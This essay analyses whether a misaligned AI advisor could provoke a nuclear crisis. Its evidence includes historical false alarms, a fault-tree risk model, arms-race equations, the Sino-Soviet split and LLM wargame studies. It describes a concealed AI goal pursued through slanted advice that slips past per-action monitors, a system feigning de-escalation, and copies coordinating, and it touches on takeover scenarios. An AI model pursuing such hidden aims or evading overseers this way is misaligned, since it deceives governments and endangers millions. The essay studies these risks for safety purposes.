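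The alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983 came from a real signal. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above an American missile field reflected sunlight into the sensors of a Soviet satellite. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Physics Today notes that he also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service only that year, and that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

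On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Officers saw within minutes that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and not Russia, although one Russian newspaper reported that the whole episode lasted about half an hour. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said afterwards that the alarm had led him to use the briefcase linking him to his nuclear commanders for the first time. Podvig doubts this account in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He says the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia has never officially disclosed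 the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 came from a state emergency worker, not from military sensors. The worker mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a warning that ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The alert followed a year of North Korean missile tests and threats between Pyongyang and Washington. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that US Pacific Command quickly verified that there was no threat. According to MPR News (2018), the state agency told the governor about the mistake after two minutes. It still took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, longer than a land-based missile would take to fly between continents. In testimony to Congress, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) blamed human error and inadequate safeguards.

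| Alarm | Relations at the time | Duration | What contradicted it | Part played by politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Quiet rivalry, getting worse | Under 6 minutes by Brown's account | Satellites and radars | May have made officers more sceptical |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Quiet rivalry, after the invasion of Afghanistan | 33 and 17 minutes | No sensor data; inconsistent numbers | No clear effect on the checks |
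| Petrov, 1983 | Very tense | Minutes; exact length unclear | Only five missiles; silent radars | Made a wrong decision more likely |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Calm | Minutes, or about half an hour | The rocket's path | Probably made officers less hurried |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Tense with North Korea | 38 minutes for the public | Pacific Command's check | Probably made the alert easier to believe |

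### What calm relations contributed

These five alarms suggest that calm relations provided little of the protection, though five harmless cases cannot settle the question. If calm had been the main protection, alarms in tense years should have gone further than alarms in calm ones. The 1995 alarm came when relations were best, yet it is the only one that may have reached a head of state as a possible attack. In 1983, when relations were worst, a lieutenant colonel judged the warning false.

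The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that low tension made officers sceptical of the 1979 warning from the beginning. That is possible, though relations were already difficult and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month. Brown's explanation of the officers' doubts concerned satellites and radars and did not mention politics.

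Another story suggests that calm may not stop a senior official from believing that an attack is under way. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so some details may have been exaggerated over time. But if the story is even roughly true, Brzezinski came to believe in the attack within minutes, despite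 the low prior that ought to have protected him, and changed his mind only when he heard about the other sensors.

But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if the alarms had coincided with serious political trouble with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. A Soviet test did cause an alarm in March 1980, when the projected path of one missile included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

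Chatham House says distrust was so high in 1983 that the satellite alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Podvig says standard Russian practice is to wait for actual nuclear explosions on Russian territory, which suggests a lower risk. The evidence from the five alarms suggests that instrument readings were the main way the errors were exposed. Calm relations helped mainly by giving officers a reason to insist on those readings and by making it less dangerous to wait for them.

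### A model of mistaken launches

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the combinations of events that could cause it. False alarms arrive at random, at a constant average rate. For the main path, the calculation is:

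yearly rate of mistaken launches = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

The model adds up such paths for both countries, during low tension and during crises. It includes both ordinary alarms and alarms from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the other country's missiles. Crises have an extra path, in which officers fail to explain a minor alarm before time runs out. If explaining an alarm takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the share still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). The model's most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes, which leaves about 0.3% of alarms unexplained when leaders have 20 minutes and about 40% when they have just over three.

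Nobody knows whether a leader would believe such an alarm in calm times, so Barrett and colleagues ran the model under both assumptions. Their base case, "Danger Calm", allows mistaken launches at any time, while "Safe Calm" allows them only in a crisis.

| Assumption | Mean chance per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Calm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Safe Calm | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

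In the model's base case, about half of the average risk comes from calm periods and the other half from crises. Crises in the model are rare and last two to four weeks, so on average they take up only about 14 hours a year. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a day of calm.

There is very little evidence about the part of that risk that arises in calm times. The model starts by treating every probability of a failure as equally likely, so if that failure has never happened in *n* opportunities, its average estimated probability is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader considered a false alarm in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, so *n* is one and the average estimated chance that a leader would launch is one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, *n* falls to zero and the estimate rises to one in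 two, even though the incident was less serious than Barrett and colleagues assumed.

Much the same happens one step earlier. If a country had two serious false alarms a year for 37 years and none reached the leader, the rule gives each new alarm a 1 in 76 chance of reaching the leader, and the yearly risk is 2 × 1/76 × 1/3, or about 0.9%. With half as many alarms, the risk is 1 × 1/39 × 1/3, still about 0.9%. The result depends on how many years have passed without an alarm reaching the leader, and hardly at all on how well the sensors work. Barrett and colleagues point out this effect and advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure.

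The model also relies on old data. Its alarm rates come from 1977 to 1983, because NORAD stopped releasing the numbers in the mid-1980s, and its estimate of how often crises occur comes mostly from the Cold War. A record of 37 years without a mistaken launch rules out only yearly risks above about 8%. Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, returns to the subject, and *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers nuclear war from any cause. The 2013 paper remains useful here because it treats calm and crisis separately, but it assumes that false alarms occur at random, and those caused by a misaligned advisor would not.

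### Where an AI advisor would fit

An AI advisor of the kind considered here has no sensors of its own. It could slant the intelligence summaries officers use to judge how hostile a rival has become, the explanation of an ambiguous signal, or the report to leaders on what the duty officers decided. But it could not make a satellite detect heat or a radar track an object. If it announced that missiles were in flight, officers at several posts would check the sensor displays and see no missiles. To deceive them, it would need forged sensor data, which it could not produce just by giving advice.

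Genuine sensor faults offer an AI advisor a better opportunity. Under the rule that Blair described, strategic intelligence could supply one of the two positive signs that NORAD needed. An advisor that had already convinced analysts that a rival was preparing to attack would only have to wait for a sensor to go wrong, and in 1979 and 1980 officers were evaluating a possible threat about twice a week. Most of those alarms lasted only minutes, though, and convincing the analysts is the hard part. It would take days or weeks, during which people with other sources could check the advisor's claims. Once leaders believed that an attack was coming, they would already be in a crisis, so the sensor fault would add to that crisis rather than start it.

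*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several current American proposals that would bring AI closer to the sensors. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors.

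Most of these tools should reduce false alarms if they work. A filter might have caught the sunlight that set off the 1983 alarm, and a fault detector might have caught the faulty chip behind the 1980 alarm. Combining the data is riskier, because the old safeguard depended on officers seeing separate sources disagree. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their bombers. Officers couldn't make that comparison if one AI system merged the data into a single picture and they no longer saw the raw feeds. A misaligned fault detector could do harm that is harder to notice, by labelling a working radar as broken when the lack of missiles on that radar was the best evidence against an attack.

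Such systems would also make advice harder to distinguish from forgery. A system that mistook a flash of sunlight for a missile would be giving bad advice, which an officer could check against the original signal, but one that drew a missile where no sensor had detected anything would be forging evidence.

Podvig thinks people place too much faith in the human operator. In June 1980, officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see that the sensors showed nothing. He asks how they would have handled an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, when calling NORAD might not have helped because nobody there knew how the system had reached it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that developers would have to train such a system on simulations, since there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks. It also warns that overconfidence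 in the system could make a future Petrov less likely to suspect an error. The same article gives reasons to doubt that armed forces would use AI this way. They test their systems strictly and want them to work, and leaders do not like to give up control over escalation. States confident that their weapons would survive a first strike also have less reason to take risks for speed.

### How far the sudden route gets

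If an advisor falsely claimed that missiles were in flight, the first of the five conditions, trust in the advisor, could well hold. Officers took NORAD's displays seriously even when they had good reason not to. The second, belief in a threat, usually fails within minutes because sensors detect no missiles. The third can hold without the second, as it did in June 1980, when bomber crews twice started their engines because procedure required it, although no leader believed an attack was under way. Nuclear forces were involved almost at once, which partly meets the fifth condition.

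Those precautions did not grow into a confrontation because the fourth condition, a response from the rival, was not met in time. Half an hour gives the other side little time to notice an alert, let alone respond. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message calling the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger", but he sent it five days later, after American newspapers had reported the story. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert with one of their own, an American defence official could only say they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

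A false claim that an attack will come within ten days is more dangerous, because radar cannot disprove it and precautions against it could last long enough for the rival to see them and respond. But officials would also have days to check the claim, and in calm relations they would start from a low prior. In the earlier worked example, a single alarm did not come close to overcoming such a prior. Officials' belief is again the condition most likely to fail first, and the main way around it is that they might take minor precautions without believing the claim.

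An AI advisor is therefore very unlikely to create a nuclear crisis between the United States and Russia just by falsely reporting missiles in flight. Falsely predicting an attack is more likely to create one, but the chance is still small. This estimate is less certain for India and Pakistan, which are not known to have comparable networks of warning satellites and whose missiles could reach each other's cities in minutes. In all these cases, a crisis would be much more likely if the advisor's readers already expected the worst of their rival.

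## Gradual worsening of relations through advice

An AI advisor could also worsen relations gradually, by giving officials many pieces of slanted advice over months or years until they expect the worst of a rival. No single piece has to raise an alarm. Radars and satellites offer little protection against this because much of the advice would consist of recommendations, which can be unwise without making a false claim that sensors could expose.

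### How precautions turn into evidence

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are on reasonable terms. Every month A's officials make dozens of small decisions that affect B, about exercises, patrols, export licences or the wording of a speech. An AI advisor drafts the papers and slightly favours the firmer choice wherever the evidence leaves room for judgement. Each choice has an ordinary justification and looks prudent. B's officials see A's actions but not the reasons for them, and they respond with some measures of their own. A's intelligence services then accurately report those measures.

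At first, B's measures are only responses to A. After some years, however, B's leaders regard A as a threat, and its planners have prepared for a war with A. A new, honest analyst in A would then correctly report that B is hostile, so the advisor hardly needs to slant anything from that point on.

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. This can happen without AI or deception, so a misaligned advisor would be strengthening an existing process.

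An advisor could also influence decisions by choosing which options to list. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary weaknesses of human judgement. Their main evidence is a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. About 32% of those offered a nuclear strike that would end the war and kill 100,000 civilians supported it, as did about 28% of those offered a strike that would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5%, but support for using nuclear weapons at all rose to 40%. The deadlier option made the other look moderate, even though every figure respondents saw was accurate within the scenario.

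The participants were members of the public making choices during an imagined war, so the result is better evidence about exploiting a crisis than about creating one. But staff also write option papers in peacetime, and an AI advisor could add a harsher option to the list without making a false statement.

Overconfidence could make officials more willing to approve firm measures. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, expects AI to make decision-makers overconfident, for example by leading them to think an enemy is more vulnerable to a first strike than it is. Egypt's leaders were similarly overconfident about their own army in 1967. Calabria focuses mostly on crises, but also argues that a more capable system would make fewer routine errors and could mislead more convincingly. Over several years of calm, the drop in routine errors would matter most, because officials would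 keep trusting the system while its advice leaned one way.

Reviewers might not notice a lean in the AI's advice. Peiris (2026), in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, points out that safety rules for AI models are applied to each action separately, so a series of acceptable actions can lead somewhere dangerous. Peiris is writing about systems that act, but the point applies at least as well to advice. An official reviewing a paper asks whether its recommendation is reasonable, and seldom asks where the last fifty recommendations were leading. Peiris adds that existing monitors for whole sequences of actions work only if someone has worked out beforehand how things could go wrong. That is less of an obstacle here, since governments already know to worry about worsening relations with a nuclear power.

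### When a spiral dies out

Most exchanges of measure and countermeasure fade away. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, wrote equations for arms races in the 1930s that help to explain why. In a much simplified version, A answers each unit of B's new military measures with *a* units of its own, and B answers each unit of A's with *b*. If A starts with one unit, B responds with *b*, A responds to that with *ab*, and so on. A's measures then add up to:

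1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*)

This holds as long as *ab* is less than 1. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, *ab* is 0.64 and A takes 2.8 units of measures in total. An advisor that doubled A's first step would double the total to 5.6. An advisor that left the first step unchanged but raised *a* from 0.8 to 1.2 would raise *ab* to 0.96 and the total to 25. Slanting A's responses has much more effect than slanting its opening move. It is also harder to spot, because each recommendation responds to something the rival actually did.

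Restraint by B is just as effective. If B cut its responses to 0.5, A's total would fall from 25 to 2.5, even with the slanted advice. Real governments don't respond at fixed rates, and budgets stop real arms races from growing forever, so the equation is useful only for showing which quantities matter.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the first of the five conditions for a nuclear crisis, trust in the advisor, already holds. If the other four (belief in a threat, visible action, a response from the rival and nuclear involvement) are independent and each has a probability of 0.3, the probability that all four occur is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008.

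The steps are not independent if one side's measures become evidence for the other. When a government visibly moves against its rival, the rival has a reason to respond, and that response gives both sides a reason to think about their nuclear forces. If the probabilities of the last two steps rise from 0.3 to 0.7 once the two sides have begun reacting to each other, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.044. This is more than five times the 0.0081 that results when all four probabilities are 0.3.

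Neither figure is an estimate of the risk. Nobody has measured the 0.3, and the result is very sensitive to it. Four independent steps at 0.2 give 0.0016, while four at 0.4 give 0.026, sixteen times as much. The calculation also doesn't specify a time period, and a 4% chance over two years would be far more worrying than the same chance over twenty. The conditions also don't happen once each, in order. Belief in a threat might grow slightly, prompt a small measure, and grow again when the rival responds. The calculation is useful only for showing why small chances shouldn't be multiplied as if each step had no effect on the likelihood of the next.

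### From alliance to nuclear threats, 1950 to 1969

The Soviet Union and China are the only nuclear-armed states to have gone from a military alliance to fighting each other, although China did not test its first bomb until 1964. Their split is the best historical evidence of how long such a change takes.

| Period | Relations | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | Alliance | Defence treaty; Soviet loans, weapons and advisers for China |
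| 1956–59 | Strained alliance | Khrushchev denounces Stalin without consulting Mao; disputes over a joint submarine fleet and Taiwan; Moscow goes back on its promise of a sample atomic bomb |
| 1960–63 | Open quarrel | Moscow withdraws its experts from China; the two parties attack each other in public |
| 1964–68 | Quiet rivalry, getting worse | Border talks fail; China tests a bomb; Soviet forces build up along the border and in Mongolia |
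| 1969 | Crisis | Border fighting, Soviet nuclear threats and a Chinese alert |

Real disputes drove the Sino-Soviet split. Mao Zedong and Nikita Khrushchev disagreed about where world communism should go and who should lead it. Khrushchev wanted to reduce tension with the United States, while Mao was shelling islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The two countries also disputed parts of their border, which followed treaties that the tsars had imposed on a weaker China. Mao found the quarrel useful against opponents at home as well. Historians still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

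By the mid-1960s each side's reactions were also making the other more hostile. Soviet leaders, alarmed by Mao's remarks about lost territory and then by the Cultural Revolution, sent more divisions to the border. Chinese leaders correctly saw that the army on their frontier was growing. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Mao had more reason to wonder whether China might be next. On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in the Ussuri River. Many historians think Mao intended the ambush as a warning to deter a Soviet attack.

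It made an attack more likely. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. In October China's leaders feared that the arrival of a Soviet delegation for border talks might be cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing and put their forces on alert.

Advice seems to have had little influence on the worsening of Chinese-Soviet relations. In early 1962 Wang Jiaxiang, who managed the Chinese party's relations with foreign communists, recommended easing tensions with several countries, including the Soviet Union. Mao rejected the idea, and Wang lost his influence. In July 1969 four marshals whom Mao had asked to study the danger of war reported that a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the near future, but China still put its forces on alert three months later. A leader who wanted good relations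 could presumably ignore alarming advice, just as Mao ignored calming advice for years. An advisor would have the most influence on leaders who had not made up their minds.

The split led to fighting nineteen years after the treaty, thirteen years after Khrushchev's speech about Stalin, and nine years after the withdrawal of the experts. An advisor trying to turn allies into enemies might therefore need a decade or more, even if it had real disputes to exploit. Relations can collapse faster. The United States and the Soviet Union went from victory over Germany to the Berlin blockade in about three years, but they had distrusted each other since 1917, and the war had united them only briefly.

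Many alliances between nuclear powers have come under strain without ending in confrontation. France built its own bomb against American wishes, left NATO's military command in 1966 and made American troops leave the country, yet the two states remained allies. The Sino-Soviet case indicates how long the only pair to go from alliance to confrontation took to do so, but not how many other pairs would do the same.

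### Fewer steps between quiet rivals

The last stage of the split, from a quiet rivalry to a nuclear crisis, took about five years. An advisor to one of today's quiet rivals would start at that stage. Leaders in Washington and Beijing, or in Delhi and Islamabad, already believe that the other side is a threat, and their forces already train with each other in mind. If the chances of belief and visible action were each 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the last two steps stayed at 0.7 each, the chance of all four would be about 0.18. Some of that risk would exist without the advisor, so the advisor would have caused only the increase.

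A recent incident suggests how little it might take to prompt a visible action. Earlier in 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an analyst's AI chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components, according to CNN reporting summarised in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials found the error and called off the operation. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model was working under direct human supervision. If the Americans had boarded the ship, the Chinese government would have had a real use of force to respond to, regardless of its cause.

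AI may also give rivals a new reason to fight. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, starts from the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. The states may be unable to commit to the settlement, have private information about their own strength, or be quarrelling over something they cannot divide. Very rapid technological progress would make commitments harder to rely on. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might see no better option than to attack before that happened.

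An honest advisor might make that argument, and a misaligned one could make it slightly more often and slightly more strongly. The essay excludes nuclear war that a misaligned AI starts on purpose, on the grounds that the mechanisms are quite different. That is true of an AI system that seizes weapons, but much less true of an AI advisor, which would have to rely on the same fears that lead states to war without AI.

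### What pulls relations back

Relations between states also improve, often for reasons no advisor controls. A new leader may discard years of suspicion. Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 after more than two decades of hostility between the United States and Communist China, including a war in Korea. But a new leader does not guarantee better relations. After Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, travelled to Moscow to see whether relations could recover. At a reception, the Soviet defence minister suggested that the Chinese get rid of Mao in the same way, and the visit failed.

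An AI advisor might outlast several leaders, since new ones inherit the files and the staff who use them. Model replacement is a more serious difficulty. Developers now release new versions several times a year, and although secure government networks may adopt them more slowly, a five-year campaign would probably involve several successive models. Unlike the sudden route, the gradual route requires each model to share the aim of the one before it. This could happen if developers trained every version in much the same way or used older models to help train newer ones.

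Trade gives businesses and finance ministries a reason to resist a quarrel between their countries, but it did not save the Sino-Soviet alliance. The Soviet Union was China's largest trading partner in the 1950s, and by 1970 trade between them had almost disappeared. Both economies were state-run, however, so there were no independent exporters to object. Trade would probably do more to restrain the United States and China today, but each government now treats some of that trade as a danger in itself, which gives an advisor a respectable reason to recommend cutting it.

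Domestic politics can slow or speed the worsening of relations. Voters may object to military spending or to the risk of war, but a politician who has called a rival dangerous finds it hard to take that back. An advisor would not have to create these incentives, but it would have no control over them.

The rival may respond with restraint, as the Americans did in November 1983. Restraint works best early on, when leaving a measure unanswered gives the other side's alarmists no evidence to cite. Restraint is harder years later, because officials who propose it must explain why they want to ignore a real build-up.

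Foreign ministries, armed services and intelligence agencies routinely disagree, and hearing them argue gives a leader some protection against a biased adviser. That protection is weaker if they all rely on the same AI system. Outside sources would also have years to expose a false picture, though they would have less to expose if it were built from true reports.

### Slanted advice and ordinary hawkishness

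Even if someone noticed that the advice leaned one way, it would be hard to show that anything was wrong with it. In a memorandum dated 1 January 1907, Eyre Crowe, an official in the British Foreign Office, argued that Britain should stand firm whether Germany was seeking to dominate Europe or merely drifting. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the office, wrote a rebuttal defending Germany's record. Historians still argue about which of them understood Germany better. If an AI advisor produced Crowe's memorandum today, no reader could tell from the text whether the system was misaligned.

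Robert Jervis, a political scientist, pointed out in the 1970s that firmness deters a state that wants to expand but provokes one that is afraid. The same recommendation can therefore be wise or disastrous depending on the rival's intentions. Nobody can observe those intentions directly, so checking the facts would not settle whether a recommendation is sound.

Whether or not a crisis occurred would not show whether slanted advice had raised the risk. If two quiet rivals have a 2% chance of a nuclear crisis each year and slanted advice raises it to 3%, the chance of at least one crisis over ten years rises from about 18% to 26%. If a crisis comes, there is about a two in three chance that it would have happened that year even without the advice, and officials will find plenty of ordinary causes for it. Distinguishing a 3% annual rate from a 2% rate by counting crises would take more than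 a thousand years of records.

The resemblance to ordinary hawkish advice is also a reason for calm. Nuclear-armed states have employed hawks for eighty years, some of them in senior posts, and nuclear crises have remained rare. An AI advisor with no more influence than a human hawk would add a danger that governments have long practice in managing.

The main question is whether a hawkish AI advisor would have more influence than a hawkish human one. Colleagues usually know who the hawks are and discount what they say, but they may treat an AI system's summary as neutral. A human hawk also works in one office at a time and eventually retires. An AI system could draft papers for hundreds of offices at once, so a slight lean might matter in aggregate even if it made no difference in any single office. On the other hand, a system that only drafts and recommends lacks the allies, reputation and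 access to the president that Cold War hawks had, and it cannot keep fighting for a policy after losing the first argument, as they could.

### One model in both capitals

The danger would increase if the same developer's model advised both governments. In the arms race equation, if only A's advisor raised *a* from 0.8 to 1.05, *ab* would be 0.84 and the exchange would still die out. If a second copy in B raised *b* by the same amount, *ab* would be 1.10 and the measures would keep growing. Each copy would need to bias its advice only slightly. The copies would not have to communicate, because identical training could give them the same aim and the same idea of how to pursue it.

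A shared model would also make consulting friendly governments a weaker check. An official in A who doubted an assessment might ask one for its view and receive a second answer from the same model.

The United States and China are the least likely pair to share a model. Peiris reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are now embedded in American military infrastructure, and for that reason alone Chinese officials would hardly let either company's models write their assessments. India and Pakistan might more plausibly build systems on the same foreign model, especially one that anybody could download and adapt. Britain and France might too, but they have no dispute for it to worsen. Different data and instructions would make the two governments' copies behave less alike. An aligned model could also help by giving both governments the same account of who had done what.

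Rival governments have also reached similar conclusions about each other without sharing an advisor. In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, cabled Washington that the Soviet leadership saw no possibility of lasting coexistence with the United States. That September Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reported that the United States was seeking world supremacy. Novikov later wrote that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had shaped the report so heavily that it was hardly his own. An AI advisor that learned to tell each leadership what it wanted to hear might produce a similar pair of documents, even if it had no goal related to war.

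### Induced war in AI takeover scenarios

In the best-known story of an AI starting a nuclear war between states, the film *Terminator 2* (1991), the United States and Russia are friendly when the war begins. A military AI fires American missiles at Russia because it expects Russia's retaliation to destroy its enemies in the United States. Unlike an advisor, this AI controls the missiles.

AI 2027, a detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is closer to the question of advice. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are already in an arms race, and fear of China persuades American officials to give a misaligned AI more power. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace agreement that serves their own purposes instead of provoking a war, which would be bad for both of them.

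An AI system that wanted power would usually depend on data centres and power stations, so it would have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war. It might still slant its advice towards hostility, because frightened governments deploy AI faster and supervise it less. It would also have reason to stop short of a crisis, but it might lose control of the escalation, as Moscow did in 1967, and a nuclear crisis could follow as a side effect.

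### How likely the gradual route is

An AI advisor is very unlikely to cause a nuclear crisis between friendly nuclear powers by gradually worsening their relations. This would require a dispute that the advisor cannot create, leaders willing to pursue it, and probably a decade or more of advice from successive AI models with the same aim.

Gradually worsening relations is the most plausible way for advice to create a crisis between quiet rivals, more so than a false warning of attack. The dispute already exists, the advice can consist almost entirely of true statements, and the rival's own reactions cause much of the deterioration. RYAN and the last years of the Sino-Soviet split both suggest that officials' fears can grow over several years in this way. But in both cases the leaders were afraid or hostile to begin with, and nobody has documented a case of an adviser secretly setting out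 to produce a nuclear crisis and succeeding.

An advisor would probably have a modest effect, making crises between rivals somewhat more frequent or bringing one forward by a few years. The size of the effect depends largely on how far officials' views shift when a system they trust consistently slants its advice in the same direction, and there is no good historical measure of that.

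## What tests of AI systems show about escalation and persuasion

The rest of the evidence has to come from experiments, and researchers have run two kinds. In the first, language models play the leaders of imaginary states or recommend what a state should do. In the second, a model tries to persuade people to believe something false.

Most of the simulations begin during a confrontation, so they are better evidence about exploiting a crisis than about creating one. The few that start without a conflict are more relevant to this question, but they use old or small models, or very simple rules.

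### Simulations that start without a conflict

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one language model control eight imaginary nations at once. Each nation had a short history and a set of goals, loosely modelled on those of a real country. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose from 27 options for each nation, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It could pick up to three actions per nation, plus any number of messages. A second model then summarised the consequences for all eight nations. The researchers tested five models, running the game ten times with each model from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a "neutral" start in which nothing had happened yet.

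The researchers scored each action by how much it raised or lowered tension, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. The table compares the neutral scenario with the invasion scenario.

| Model | Average score, neutral | Average score, invasion | Nuclear actions per run, neutral | Nuclear actions per run, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
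| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.3 |

GPT-4-Base was not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is weak evidence about the systems a government would use. In one run, its stated reason for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Of the other four models, only GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons, in about one in 500 actions.

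Starting from a neutral scenario rather than an invasion made surprisingly little difference. For every model, the margins of error around the two scores overlap, and GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons slightly more often in the neutral scenario. These results don't establish that a calm start gives no protection, because the nations' descriptions made some of them want to overturn the world order and others want to preserve it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that these goals could conflict from the outset, so the neutral scenario was closer to a rivalry without open conflict than to friendly relations. They also say that they did not sufficiently study how the models behaved without conflicting goals, a test that would show whether a model can create a dispute where none exists.

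One result is relevant to the gradual route. Military strength rose over time with every model and in every starting scenario, even though the models could choose to disarm and disarmament made a nation more stable. In one example, GPT-3.5 was playing a nation called Red when its rival, Purple, acquired nuclear weapons. The model described this as a threat to Red's security and ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple. This is an example of the security dilemma, but in a simulation that covered only two weeks and had no budgets, sceptical generals or delays between an order and its effect.

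All of these models date from 2023 and are obsolete, but the results still matter because later researchers reused the game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral start with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried to reduce its escalation. Each nation already had to write out its private thoughts before acting. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation as well cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48%. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

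Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their evidence comes from one model and ten runs per condition, and they did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their goals. Even so, their results suggest that officials could correct an accidental bias towards escalation with little effort. This might not work for a deliberate bias, because a system with a concealed aim could write a paragraph about de-escalation and still recommend what it had intended. And if 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, a similarly short text could presumably raise it, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this.

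### A game that usually ends in the first round

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used newer models and a much simpler game. In each round, two agents run by the same model choose whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing each other's choice. Any attack ends the game. The instructions rank the outcomes for each agent from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, peace, both sides attacking, and doing nothing while the other side attacks. A peaceful game stops after ten rounds, but the agents do not know this. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games.

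| Rules | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Two agents, public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents who know the game has ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |

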